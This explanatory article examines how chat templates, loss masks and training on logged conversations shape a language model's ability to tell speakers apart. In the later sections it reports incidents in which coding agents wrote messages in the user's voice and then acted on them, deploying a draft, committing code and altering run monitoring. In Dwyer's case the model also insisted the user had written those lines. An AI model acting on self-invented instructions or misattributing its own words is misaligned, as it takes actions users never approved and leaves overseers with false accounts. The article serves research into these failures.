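# How training on logged conversations affects a language model's sense of who is speaking

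## How a chat model is told who is speaking

A chat model is a language model that developers have trained to hold conversations, in which a person and the model take turns writing messages. The company that runs the model often keeps a deployment log, a record of the conversation, any background instructions and the output of any tools the model used. Developers train later models on some of these logs. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) describes the practice for Claude Opus 5, one of the company's chat models. Anthropic may train on chats and coding sessions when a user sends feedback or otherwise gives permission, and on data from employees' use of internal-only versions. It also trains on text that language models generated. Elsewhere in the field, such text includes synthetic dialogues, in which a model wrote both sides.

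A model's past conversations therefore become training examples for the same model or its successor, including any mistakes made by the model or its users. Suppose an assistant once wrote a line that should have come from the user, and nobody removed it. The line is logged as part of the assistant's reply, and training on that log can make the next model more likely to write another like it. There is little direct evidence on whether this happens often enough to matter. Answering that question requires understanding how a model tells speakers apart.

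### One stream of tokens

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words that software represents as numbers. The tokens form a single sequence, and the model's basic task is to predict the next one. If the model is given the speaker's name, the name has to be part of that sequence. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers who work with open models, describes a chat as "still just a sequence of tokens".

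The chat template is the fixed format that turns a conversation into that sequence. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example with four messages. A system message, which holds instructions from whoever set up the chatbot, tells the model to talk like a pirate. The user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting, the assistant replies "Oh just 6", and the user asks whether it is sure.

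The template turns these four messages into one string. The string begins with a marker that opens a message, the word "system", the pirate instruction and a marker that closes the message. The helicopter question, the assistant's answer and the user's doubt follow in the same format, labeled "user", "assistant" and "user". The template ends the string with another opening marker and the word "assistant", and the model continues from there.

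The label before each message is the role tag, and the closing marker is the end-of-turn token. This token separates one message from the next in the text the model reads. When the model produces one, the surrounding software stops generation. Without that software, the model would go on predicting tokens. Hugging Face warns that if a programmer leaves out the "assistant" tag at the end of the prompt, some models may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

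Templates vary considerably, even between models built on the same base. Hugging Face compares two chat models built on Mistral-7B. Zephyr has a tag for each speaker, while Mistral's own chat version brackets only the user's messages and leaves the assistant's text without an opening tag. Google's DiffusionGemma uses four roles, according to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026): system, user, model and tool. The tool role is for results from software the model has called. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), an experiment that puts identical words under different role tags, lists the exact opening and closing tokens for every model it tests, because each model family writes the same role differently.

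When one model is trained on conversations from another model family, copying the formatted string can misalign the role boundaries, as *Beyond Token Alignment* (2026) points out. It can also double the closing tokens or make a truncated answer look complete. The paper's remedy is to keep the conversation as a list of messages and format it with each model's own template.

### The harness

The harness is the software that assembles the model's input string, runs its tools and decides when the model generates. It may be a thin layer for an ordinary chatbot, but it does much more for a coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which edits files and runs commands for long stretches without supervision. The harness also fixes settings that the user may never touch. For example, Anthropic describes on its engineering blog how the product layer picks a default level of reasoning effort and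 sends it with each request.

A harness can also remove text from the model's input. Many recent models write out private reasoning before they answer. In posts on the forum LessWrong, Young noted that developers commonly drop this reasoning from the input once the user sends a new message. According to Anthropic's documentation, which Young quotes, the company's newer large models keep it by default. Young's quick test, which he called "not particularly rigorous", suggested that Claude Code drops it anyway. InfoQ (2026) reported that Claude Code was supposed to clear old reasoning once after an idle period, but a 2026 bug made it do so on every turn for the rest of the session, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach.

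A log can therefore differ from what the model read. A developer who later renders the full conversation, including the reasoning, may be training on an input that no model ever received.

### How a model learns the format

Role tags mean nothing to a model until training gives them a meaning. That training has several stages.

In pretraining, the developer trains the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model continues documents and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert notes that a base model given a question about the capital of France might continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy.

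Supervised fine-tuning uses conversations that the developer has put into the chat template. The model learns to predict the replies, with the same loss function as in pretraining. A loss mask, which determines which tokens count as targets, usually excludes the user's messages.

In preference training, people or other models judge which of two replies to the same prompt is better, and the developer shifts the model towards the preferred kind of reply. In a common version, the developer first trains a reward model that gives each reply a score r. The probability that a judge prefers reply 1 to reply 2 is 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), which depends only on the difference between the scores and equals one half when the scores are equal.

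In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, and training raises the probability of those that score well. The score may come from a reward model. For mathematics and code, it often comes from an automatic check of the answer.

A chat model learns most of the basic turn format during supervised fine-tuning. A small exercise that accompanies Lambert's book shows this with a base model of about a billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, the model rambles, repeats the prompt and produces malformed role markers. After a few hundred training steps, it answers the same prompts briefly and ends each answer with the proper token.

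The stages also differ in whose text the model learns from. Text is on-policy if it was generated by the model now reading or training on it, and off-policy otherwise. Reinforcement learning mainly uses on-policy text, because the model has just written it. Supervised fine-tuning usually uses off-policy text. Even most deployment logs are off-policy, because the version that generated the replies is rarely the exact version being trained. A product can keep the same name for months while its weights change.

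Models process the two kinds of text differently. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) measured the entropy of a model's predictions, meaning how spread out they are, as it read a passage. After chat training, entropy was three to four times lower on text the model had written itself than on off-policy text.

### Who wrote what in a log

A role tag records the slot a message occupied. It does not record the author, and for most slots there are several candidates.

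| Part of the log | Who may have written it | On-policy for the model in training? |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The model's developer, or the business that built the product | Rarely |
| Message under the user tag | A person, a script, a model posing as a person, or the harness | Only if the same model played the user |
| Message under the assistant tag | The current model, an earlier version, another model, or a person who supplied or edited the text | Only if the current model wrote it |
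| Tool result | A program, a web page, a file, or another model | Rarely |

Messages in the user slot can come from programs as well as people. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reports that Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to draw more than 16 million exchanges from its Claude models. At that volume, programs probably sent most of the messages. In a log, all of them would carry the same user tag as messages from people.

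The assistant slot can also contain text the model didn't write. Programmers can write the opening words of a reply and have the model continue from there, a technique called prefilling, which Hugging Face recommends for getting answers in a set format. They can also invent a whole earlier reply. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) did this in an experiment for *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, giving a model that consistently preferred indie games an earlier assistant message that argued for blockbusters. A log of that conversation would give the invented message and the model's own reply the same assistant tag.

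### Four abilities that can fail separately

A model's "sense of roles" is shorthand for things researchers can measure. Some are behaviours, such as where the model ends a message or how it answers when asked who wrote a line. Others are internal representations, which are patterns of activity inside the network that differ according to the source of the text. Neither kind of measurement implies that the model experiences anything.

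Turn-taking means ending one's own message at the right point and leaving the next one to the other speaker. Young saw this fail while Claude Code was monitoring training runs in a loop. Between checks, Claude Code wrote unprompted messages that began with "Human:" and then acted on them, in some cases changing how it monitored the runs.

A role boundary is the separation a model keeps between text from different speakers in one conversation. In *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code*, the programmer Dwyer (2026) describes a case where this separation failed. Dwyer asked Claude for the five worst typos in a draft article. Claude listed them, then wrote "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." Claude mistook its own words for an instruction from Dwyer and published the draft with the typos in it.

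Self-attribution is a model's judgement, stated or implicit, that a message in the conversation is its own. Wang and colleagues showed models transcripts of coding work and asked whether the assistant messages were theirs. Claude Opus 4.6 answered "not me" almost every time, even for most of the tasks it had completed successfully. It also gave this answer about other models' transcripts, so its answers carried almost no information about authorship.

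Named identity is the model name and developer that a model gives when asked what it is. *Some models don't identify with their official name*, a 2026 LessWrong post, reports testing 102 models with 32 short prompts each, such as "What is your name?" and its Chinese equivalent. Thirty-eight of the models identified themselves as a different model at least once. DeepSeek V3 said it was ChatGPT, and Kimi K2.5 answered "hi" by introducing itself as Claude.

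These last replies show that a model can lack one of these abilities while the others are intact. Kimi answered "hi" with a good greeting in the right slot but gave the wrong name. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave wrong names only on Chinese prompts, so the fault can depend on the language of the question. The name a model gives itself also shifts quickly between releases. *STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026) hid the identity question inside puzzles and stories, and found that Kimi K2.5 plainly misidentified itself in 61% of conversations and its successor K2.6 in 11%. Such prompts invite role play, so these percentages are a poor guide to everyday use, but the two versions can be compared because they were given the same prompts.

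Opus 4.6 is the reverse case. It alternated correctly with its tools through the many steps of a coding task, but failed to recognise the result as its own work. In another incident, which a reader described in reply to Young, Claude wrote "Yes, please commit" on the user's behalf. When the user objected, Claude replied that the message had looked like the user's but wasn't, and disregarded the message. Turn-taking had failed, but the role boundary recovered after a single correction. In Dwyer's case it did not recover. When asked about the deployment, Claude insisted "that was your message", so turn-taking, the role boundary and self-attribution all failed over the same line.

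General competence does not guarantee any of this. In *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026) had 11 open models answer a question and then write the next message under the user tag. In the Qwen3.5 family, accuracy on school mathematics rose from about 41% for the smallest model to 96.8% for the largest. Yet when the models always chose their most likely next token, almost none of their "user" messages reacted to the answer as a user might. The models tended to repeat the original question or continue as the assistant. With more random sampling, 22% of one model's messages did react as a user might, so that model had some of the ability but seldom showed it.

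The cause of the Claude Code incidents is unsettled. Dwyer at first blamed the software, which fits Lambert's claim that modern models follow the chat format with "perfect consistency". In a follow-up, *Claude mixes up who said what* (2026), Dwyer suggested that the harness was labelling Claude's internal reasoning as user messages. If so, Claude was reading its input correctly when it insisted that the user had spoken. Dwyer then added that people had reported similar behaviour with other models and interfaces, often in conversations close to the maximum length a model can read, so a fault in one company's harness is less likely to explain every case. One of Young's readers guessed instead that Anthropic had trained the model to predict the user's messages as well. Only the raw token string could show where the stray tag came from in any one incident, and the published accounts consist mostly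 of screenshots.

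## Which parts of a logged conversation the model learns to write

Young's reader made a guess about the loss mask used in Claude's training. During training, a model processes every token of a logged conversation, but the mask determines which tokens it learns to produce. A developer can change the mask with a few lines of code, which changes what the model learns from the same log.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook on building AI agents, gives two reasons for the usual mask, which counts only the assistant's words toward the training loss: predicting the user's question wastes training signal, and it can lead the model to memorise prompts instead of learning to answer them. Neither reason is about helping the model tell the speakers apart, so if the mask also helps with that, it is a side effect.

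### The masked loss

Number the tokens of a conversation from x₁ to x_T. The loss is then

L(θ) = −(1/M) Σₜ mₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) is the probability the model gives to the token at position t after reading all the tokens before it. The logarithm of that probability is zero if the model was certain of the right token, and it falls steeply as the probability shrinks. The mask mₜ is 1 if token t counts toward the loss and 0 if it doesn't. Σₜ adds up the terms over all positions, M is the number of tokens that count, and the minus sign makes the loss L positive. Training moves θ in the direction that lowers L.

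When the model predicts a token during training, the earlier tokens always come from the log. If the model would have answered "Cusco" where the log has "Lima", it still receives "Lima" as input when predicting what comes next.

In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) used this loss, without the division by M, to train Tülu, a family of open chat models. They set mₜ to 1 for every token after an assistant tag and before the next user tag, including the marker that closes the reply, so the model learns to end replies as well as write them. Replies in ShareGPT, a collection of chats that users had shared, averaged 358 tokens, so the closing marker supplies less than 0.3% of the terms in the sum.

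### One conversation under four masks

For example, a user asks for the capital of Peru and the assistant answers "Lima". The user then writes "And Chile" and the assistant answers "Santiago". If each role tag, word and end-of-turn token counts as one token and punctuation is ignored, the conversation has 15 tokens. The table marks the tokens that count towards the loss.

| Position | Token | All assistant turns | Final assistant turn | Whole conversation | User turns only |
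|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | user tag | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | Capital | – | – | yes | yes |
| 3 | of | – | – | yes | yes |
| 4 | Peru | – | – | yes | yes |
| 5 | end-of-turn token | – | – | yes | yes |
| 6 | assistant tag | – | – | yes | – |
| 7 | Lima | yes | – | yes | – |
| 8 | end-of-turn token | yes | – | yes | – |
| 9 | user tag | – | – | yes | – |
| 10 | And | – | – | yes | yes |
| 11 | Chile | – | – | yes | yes |
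| 12 | end-of-turn token | – | – | yes | yes |
| 13 | assistant tag | – | – | yes | – |
| 14 | Santiago | yes | yes | yes | – |
| 15 | end-of-turn token | yes | yes | yes | – |

When all assistant turns count toward the loss, the model has four target tokens. If it gives "Lima" a probability of 0.8, the token after it 0.9, "Santiago" 0.5 and the last token 0.95, the loss is the average negative log probability, (0.22 + 0.11 + 0.69 + 0.05) / 4, or about 0.27. Most of the loss comes from "Santiago", so training has the most to correct there.

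When only the final assistant turn counts, "Lima" becomes context, just like the user's words, and the model practises only giving the second answer and stopping. Developers who use this mask but want to train on every reply can "unroll" the conversation, as Lambert describes, by making one training sample per reply and cutting off whatever came later. Here that gives two samples, with the same four targets as before. One advantage is that each sample can have its own context. If the harness removes old reasoning between turns, a developer can remove it from the later sample too, so that the model trains on what it would have read.

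The whole-conversation mask has 14 targets, which are all the tokens except the first, since nothing comes before it. The model is now trained to write the question about Peru as well as the answer. It is also trained to write the tags, so at position 9 it learns that a user tag follows its own end-of-turn token. Nobody would notice this in ordinary use, because the software stops generation at position 8. If the software didn't stop there, a model trained this way would probably continue with a user tag and an invented user message.

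*Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested a version that leaves the template's tokens out of the loss. This could harm turn-taking if the end-of-turn token counts as part of the template, because then only the seven ordinary words remain as targets and the model isn't trained to end a message.

Under the user-only mask, the targets are the two questions and the tokens that close them, so the model learns to write as the person. It still has to read "Lima", because "And Chile" makes little sense without it.

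All four masks select text by its role tag, so under the usual mask anything in the assistant's slot becomes a training target, whoever wrote it. Masking the user's side does not correct wrong labels in a log.

### What masked text still teaches

Setting mₜ to 0 removes a token from the sum but leaves it in the context of every later prediction. To predict "Santiago", the model has to use "And Chile" and, eight tokens further back, "Capital", both of which are masked. Training adjusts the weights so that the network reads those words in a way that makes "Santiago" more likely. The network reads and writes with the same weights, so masking can't keep training from changing the weights it reads with.

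In *Search From the Start*, Ponkshe, Je and colleagues (2026) relied on this effect in pretraining. They inserted web searches and their results into ordinary documents, then trained models on the documents and the search queries while masking the results. The models learned to use search results well without being trained to write them. On questions that need factual knowledge, a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained this way matched or beat a 3.3-billion-parameter model trained without searches. After further fine-tuning, the search-trained models were also more likely than the ordinary models to follow search results that contradicted established facts. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the masked results from that of the unmasked queries, but the models could hardly have followed the results if they had ignored them.

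Shekkizhar and colleagues provide closer evidence, from chat. Their test has models write the next message under the user tag. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, on about 5,000 multi-turn conversations built from 200 competition maths problems, counting only the assistant's turns towards the loss. The share of "user" messages that reacted sensibly to the answer still rose from 1% to 48% on one set of prompts, from 2% to 46% on another, and from 36.7% to 54.4% on health conversations.

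That is a large change in text the model was not directly trained to write. The simplest explanation is that the model learned how users react because good replies in a long conversation depend on what the user has just said. Part of the rise may also come from the model losing an old habit, since Qwen models usually repeat the original question when they write under the user tag. The training also lowered accuracy on school maths from 62.9% to 40.3%. A second version, trained by reinforcement learning and also scored only on the assistant's side, kept its accuracy but improved much less, to 10% and 9.1% on the first two sets.

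Masking limits what a model practises writing, but not what it learns to expect from the other speaker. If the model generates text after a user tag, it can write some of what it expects the user to say.

### The same logs, with the roles reversed

In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained on the user's side of real logs and treated the assistant's side as context. They wanted realistic simulated users for testing chatbots. Their data came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT. After removing near-duplicates (one prompt template alone appeared in 81,196 conversations), they split the rest by user and kept 343,951 conversations for training.

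Each training sample began with a short summary, written by GPT-4o, of what the user wanted from the conversation. A conversation with K user messages became K + 1 samples. The model learned to write the next user message in the first K samples, and to produce a special token meaning that the user had left in the last one. The resulting models, UserLM-1b and UserLM-8b, began as base versions of Meta's Llama with about one and eight billion parameters.

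Naous and colleagues first measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power L, counting only the user's tokens. A perplexity of 7 means that the model's predictions are as uncertain, on average, as a choice among seven equally likely tokens. On PRISM, a separate set of 8,011 conversations, UserLM-8b scored 7.42 when given the summary, while the base Llama scored 40.86 and Meta's assistant version of it scored 36.29. The training therefore made the model better at predicting what users write.

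They then tested behaviour. For first-turn diversity, they had each model write 2,000 opening messages and measured how little vocabulary the messages shared. For role adherence, they had the simulated user ask a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it didn't know and asked the user for the answer. The simulated user failed if it left the user's role and answered. For termination, they compared where a model ended the conversation with where the real user had stopped. They scored this with F1, which is high only if a model catches most of the real endings and rarely stops elsewhere.

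| Model playing the user | First-turn diversity (%) | Role adherence (%) | Termination (F1, out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, told to act as a user | 74.42 | 38.85 | 1.38 |
| GPT-4o-mini, told to act as a user | 66.10 | 80.20 | 15.31 |
| Llama3-8b assistant, told to act as a user | 81.31 | 63.25 | 3.51 |
| USP-8b, an earlier simulator trained on user messages | 94.37 | 98.05 | 21.31 |
| UserLM-8b, from the base model | 94.55 | 93.95 | 63.54 |
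| UserLM-8b, from the assistant model | 89.04 | 95.45 | 56.96 |

Real users scored 94.01% on diversity. The other two columns have no human figure, which matters most for role adherence, because some real people would answer if a chatbot asked them to, and the test would count them as failures. The test checks for only this one slip, but GPT-4o made it in about three out of five conversations, even though it had been prompted to act as a user.

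USP-8b, which also learned from real users' messages, held the user's role better than UserLM-8b did but was poor at ending conversations. Naous and colleagues had trained their own models to produce the token that ends the conversation, whereas USP-8b was only instructed to use it. Staying in a role and knowing when to end a conversation seem to be separate skills, and a model may learn one from a log without the other.

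Starting from the assistant version of the 8b model instead of the base model affected the style of the messages but had little effect on which role the model played. Perplexity on PRISM was 27.25 when training started from the assistant version, compared with at most 14.92 from the base model. A detector of AI-written text gave messages from the assistant-trained version an average 57% chance of being written by a human, compared with 80% for those from the base-trained version. Role adherence was slightly higher for the assistant-trained version.

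These simulators still need workarounds. When Naous and colleagues used UserLM-8b to play the user in coding and maths tasks, they had to filter out messages that repeated an earlier one word for word, and they blocked the ending token. With those fixes, GPT-4o as the assistant scored 57.4% on the tasks, down from 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, repeated the recipe on 268,636 WildChat conversations. They kept each conversation whole and computed the loss on every user message and its end-of-turn token. Their version of Llama 3 8B reached a perplexity of 4.06, close to the 4.33 that UserLM-8b scored on its own WildChat test set.

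The scores before training are much further apart. The same base model scored 7.71 for Suh and colleagues and 48.13 for Naous and colleagues. The two teams prepared and scored the text differently, so the score before training is a poor guide to how well an untrained model predicts what users write. Suh and colleagues also trained three simulators from assistant models in the Qwen family, and these scored between 4.01 and 4.85 after training. The comparison is rough because different model families divide text into different tokens, but it shows no sign of the large penalty that Naous and colleagues found for starting from an assistant model.

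One set of logs can therefore train a model to write either speaker's turns. Neither team tested whether one model can learn both roles and keep them separate, since each simulator played only the user.

### What changes when developers change the mask

Several experiments have compared masks, mostly to see which gives better answers. Shi and colleagues counted the prompt as well as the reply in the loss and tested the results on 21 benchmarks. The change helped most when prompts were long and replies short, or when there were few training examples. On one such dataset, the share of answers that a judge model preferred to those of an older OpenAI model rose from 4.4% to 9.8%. On LIMA, a set of about a thousand carefully chosen examples, the share stayed at 33%. They argue that a model trained on little reply text soon overfits to it, and that the prompts give the model something else to predict.

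In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) weighted prompt tokens and reply tokens separately, using values between 0 and 1 rather than only 0 or 1. They trained 525 models on different combinations of weights. The usual mask never had the best average score in any of the 15 pairings of model and dataset, and weighting all tokens equally had the best average in one. The best weights beat the usual mask by 6.55% on average, but that figure overstates their advantage because Chatterjee and colleagues picked the best of 35 settings after seeing the scores. The best of 35 will usually beat any one setting by luck alone. *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages* (2025) makes a more direct comparison, between two models that differ only in the mask. The average score was 39.4 with the prompt counted and 38.7 without.

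These results are a poor guide to training on deployment logs. In Flan V2, a collection of academic tasks rewritten as instructions, prompts averaged 356 tokens and answers 31, according to Wang, Ivison and colleagues, so including every token in the loss means training mostly on prompts. In ShareGPT, which is much more like a deployment log, the user's messages would make up only about a sixth of the text. More importantly, none of these benchmarks tests whether a model stops in the right place or correctly identifies which words are its own.

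An ablation in *Stranger, Fan, or Peer?* by Occhipinti, Nissim and Guerini (2026) comes closest to a test of roles. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to speak as film characters, each with a short biography. One version learned from every token in the sample, including the biographies and the other speaker's lines. The other learned only from the main character's final line. They then generated 4,375 dialogues with each version and checked whether the characters' lines contained rare words from a biography.

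Words from the main character's biography appeared in the other speaker's lines in 2.6% of dialogues with the full loss and 1.9% with the mask. Words from the other speaker's biography appeared in the main character's lines in 1.3% of dialogues with the full loss and 1.7% with the mask. These differences amount to about 32 and 15 dialogues, and only the first is in the direction one would expect if the full loss makes the model confuse the speakers. The full loss had also trained the model to write out biographies, which could explain some copying without any confusion over who was speaking. Both versions copied far less than the same model before fine-tuning, whose dialogues showed each kind of copying about 30% of the time, so any effect of the mask here was small compared with the effect of training on dialogue.

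### Does learning both parts blur them?

Computing the loss over a whole conversation trains the model to write the user's messages as well as the assistant's. The model writes both with the same weights, so practice in one part could affect the other, and there is decent evidence that it does. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that training a model on assistant turns changed what it wrote as the user. Chatterjee and colleagues found that training a base model on prompts alone, with no loss on the replies, often made it better at following instructions. UserLM-8b kept some of an assistant's style when it was trained from an assistant model.

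The argument is weak at its final step, the claim that the carry-over includes confusion about whose turn it is. Sharing a style or skill is very different from a model writing "Please deploy" and then obeying it.

Role tags are a good reason to doubt that step. A model learns separately what tends to follow a user tag and what tends to follow an assistant tag, and it would predict the log badly if it mixed them up. Computing the loss on the whole conversation penalises assistant prose in the user's turn, which the usual mask never does. In tests by Shekkizhar and colleagues, for example, 70% of the "user" messages written by OpenAI's open gpt-oss models copied or paraphrased the assistant's answer. By this reasoning, training on both parts could help the model distinguish the two speakers.

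For text close to a correct tag, this objection looks stronger than the argument it answers. It is weaker where tags are wrong or far away, as they may be in a log with harness messages in the user's slot or in a very long agent session. It also doesn't address the problem at position 9, where the whole-conversation mask trains the model to follow its own reply with a user tag. A developer could avoid this by masking the role tags while still including the words from both sides in the loss.

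No published experiment appears to have trained one model on the same logs under each mask and then tested how well it distinguishes the roles. Such an experiment would take fairly little compute, since Naous and colleagues trained UserLM-1b in 62 hours on four graphics cards. A researcher could let each model run past its end-of-turn token, count the user messages it generates, and then ask it who wrote which line. If learning the user's part blurs the roles, the whole-conversation model should do worse even with the tags masked from the loss. If the tags keep the parts separate, masking them should remove most of the generated user messages, and the whole-conversation model should identify who wrote what at least as well as the others.

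## Turn-taking: learning when to stop

A model can write the user's messages, and this ability becomes visible when the model's turns don't end properly. For a turn to end properly, the model has to give the end-of-turn token a high probability once its reply is complete, and the harness has to stop generation when the model produces that token.

Suppose a reply is finished, and the model gives the end-of-turn token a probability of 0.99 and one other token the remaining 0.01. Software normally picks the next token at random in proportion to these probabilities, so the model carries on about once in a hundred turns. A setting called temperature, T, raises the odds between any two tokens to the power 1/T. At T = 1, the odds of stopping are 99 to 1. At T = 0.5, they are 99², or 9,801 to 1, and the model carries on about once in ten thousand turns. The harness sends the temperature with the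 request, so how often the model overruns depends on the harness as well as the weights.

Most overruns are probably harmless, because the model adds a sentence and then gets another chance to stop. An overrun is serious when it functions as a user's turn. The harness can recognise the template's real role tag and stop, but if the model spells out "Human:" as plain text, it gets through unless a programmer has programmed the harness to check for it.

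The harness can also fail after the model has stopped correctly. Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI agent. In *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript* (2026), a thread on its support forum, staff confirmed that after a complete reply, Cursor's software sometimes sent the model a message saying that the reply had been interrupted and that it should continue, which the model then did.

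### How training spoils the ending

Developers can accidentally leave the closing token out of the loss. Training software fills short examples up to a common length with padding tokens, which it excludes from the loss. Programmers often reuse the end-of-sequence token as padding, and a mask that excludes every copy of that token also excludes the real one at the end of the reply. If training started from a chat model that already stopped well, the problem may take a while to appear, because the new data doesn't directly train the model out of stopping.

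Truncated logs cause a different problem. When a log exceeds the training length limit, the software cuts it, perhaps in the middle of a reply. If the software then adds a closing token to the partial reply, the model learns to stop mid-sentence. Without the token, the model just has one fewer example of stopping, which hardly matters. Deployment logs contain many partial replies even before this cutting, because users interrupt replies and products limit their length. If the log doesn't record why generation stopped, a partial reply looks like a finished one.

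If half the training logs end a message with one separator token and half with another, the model may give each a probability of about 0.5 at the end of a reply. A harness that stops generation on only one of them will then miss about half the endings. When it misses one, the model keeps generating, and it may write the user's next message because that is what followed the separator in its training logs.

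The first version of Vicuna, a 2023 chat model trained on ShareGPT conversations, separated turns by putting three hash signs before each speaker's name. According to the documentation for FastChat, the software released with Vicuna, version 1.1 replaced them with the end-of-sequence token, which made it easier to decide when to stop generating and worked better with other software. Markdown, a common formatting language, also uses three hash signs to mark a heading, so software that stops at them can cut off an answer that contains a heading. Version 1.1 also corrected the loss computation, so comparing the two versions would not isolate the effect of the separator.

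Developers also pack several short logs into one training sequence to avoid wasting computation on padding. The last reply in one log is then followed directly by the first message of another. If the loss covers the whole sequence, the model learns to predict an unrelated opening message after a conversation ends. The usual loss mask prevents this, but the model can still use tokens from one conversation when predicting replies in the next unless the developer blocks attention between them.

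### Small error rates in long runs

If a model has a probability p of overrunning each turn, and turns are independent, the chance of at least one overrun in n turns is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the chance of an overrun is p = 1% per turn, the chance of at least one in n = 100 turns is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With p = 0.01%, it is about 1%. At the higher rate, an overrun becomes more likely than not after 69 turns. A person chatting may never reach that many, but a coding agent can, because it has to stop and hand over every time it calls a tool.

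Assuming that overruns are independent is optimistic, because one overrun could make the next more likely. An overrun that stays in the conversation is an example of the assistant writing as the user, and it remains in the model's context for every later turn.

Popular products also handle so many turns that even rare faults become visible. If 0.01% of turns overran, a product handling ten million turns a day would produce a thousand overruns daily. A few dozen alarming screenshots could therefore come from a product with a very low overrun rate. It's impossible to calculate the actual rate from the published cases because nobody counted the turns that ended properly.

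### Coding agents that answered themselves

The earliest dated case is from January 27, 2026, when Dwyer first noticed the problem. The unrequested deployment was one of two examples. In the other, Claude failed to finish a search for cheap flights and asked whether to run it again. It then wrote "That's enough, thanks!" on Dwyer's behalf, picked out the best fare and added that Dwyer would check the missing routes by hand.

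In April, Dwyer collected cases from other people. In one, Claude wrote an instruction to tear down an H100, an expensive AI chip, and attributed it to the user. In another, the programmer nathell was using Claude to translate a codebase from Haskell to Clojure. Claude asked, "Shall I commit this progress?" After several background commands finished, Claude answered its own question with "Yes, go ahead and commit! Great progress."

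The same thing happened with the late-March commit message that Young's reader reported. Claude asked a question, a notice arrived that a background agent had finished, and then the answer came. Young's own cases, in which the messages were headed "Human:", involved both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

In these cases Claude got a new turn before the user had spoken. When a question is still open, the most predictable next text is an answer, and a completion notice doesn't supply one. Putting the notice under the user tag may make this worse. Anthropic's documentation page *Mid-conversation system messages* explains that Claude treats a message under the user tag as coming from the end user, and one under the system tag as coming from whoever runs the application. A harness that delivers its own notices under the user tag therefore presents them as the user's words. One developer who builds on Claude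 Code reported that its saved transcripts give messages from subagents (helper models that the main agent starts) the type "user" and mark the difference in other fields. A saved transcript isn't the string that the model read, so this report only suggests that the model saw those messages under the user tag.

In May, the problem turned up in a different harness, Cursor. Opus 4.7 had offered a user a choice of next steps. A message then appeared with the heading "Human:", a date, a time and the Chinese for "I choose B". The user had sent nothing, but the agent acted on the choice. Cursor's staff said the model sometimes repeats the tags their software wraps around real messages, and that the software failed to neutralise them.

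The model could have copied the invented message's wrapper from real messages earlier in the session, so it needn't have learned that format from logs of other people's conversations.

### Opus 5 and the unfinished message

On July 27, 2026, posts began circulating on X about odd replies from the newly released Claude Opus 5. The next day, *I sent Claude Opus 5 “- – -”* (Austin's Nerdy Things, 2026) reported 1,369 test calls through two services that run the model. Opus 5 ran the tests and drafted the analysis, and an OpenAI model checked the statistics.

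When the user's message was three dashes and there was no system prompt, Opus 5 often wrote an entire document, such as a short story or a technical specification. Ten identical calls returned between 17 and 4,867 tokens, and the model ended its turn normally in all ten. Its mistake came at the start, when it treated the user's message as unfinished.

The replies sometimes continued the user's text from its last letter, but only when the text looked like part of a document. When a message broke off at "layout: post", as in the settings at the top of a blog file, some replies began with "_id" or "_title", extending the word "post". When a plain sentence broke off mid-word, Opus 5 pointed out in all 12 trials that the message seemed incomplete.

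Telling Claude that it was chatting with a user through a messaging interface prevented this, and it wrote no documents in 24 calls. Without a system prompt, it responded to the three dashes with a document in seven to ten of 12 calls, and letting it reason first didn't help. With the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", it did so in nine of 12 calls, but in only one when it reasoned first.

Austin's Nerdy Things also describes two cases in which the model invented a user and then replied. In one, Opus 5 wrote a message from someone learning to make mooncakes for a grandmother, which broke off at "Am I". It then reasoned about what the user had been about to ask and gave advice on the dough. This is much closer to the coding cases, and it happened in a very short conversation.

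By July 29 people were using a simpler prompt, "see the below" followed by a dash. *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (2026), a forum post that collected the results, reports that Claude consistently said the user had written the text when the user asked about it afterwards. Luke Nicholls, a researcher who studies how chatbots reinforce delusions, generated several hundred replies for *What Claude Saw Below* (2026) and got the same response to follow-up questions. Some replies changed speaker partway through. After an alarming passage in its own voice, Claude would write as Nicholls, explaining that the passage came from a novel in progress.

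Nicholls could no longer trigger the effect reliably in Opus 5 after August 2 and suspected a fix, but knew of no public comment from Anthropic. For the coding cases, the closest thing to an official account is Anthropic's explanation of a series of Claude Code faults that spring. Anthropic linked one of them, a bug that kept clearing old reasoning, to forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. The explanation doesn't mention invented user messages, which Dwyer had already seen in January.

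### Four explanations and their predictions

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Harness error | The raw token string contains a user tag that the model didn't write, and the fault stays within one product |
| Lost role tags | Restoring the tags, or describing the conversation in words, stops the fault |
| Training on user text | The model writes plausible user messages in any harness, and more of them if its training loss included the user's side |
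| Very long context | The rate per turn rises as the conversation grows, and short conversations escape |

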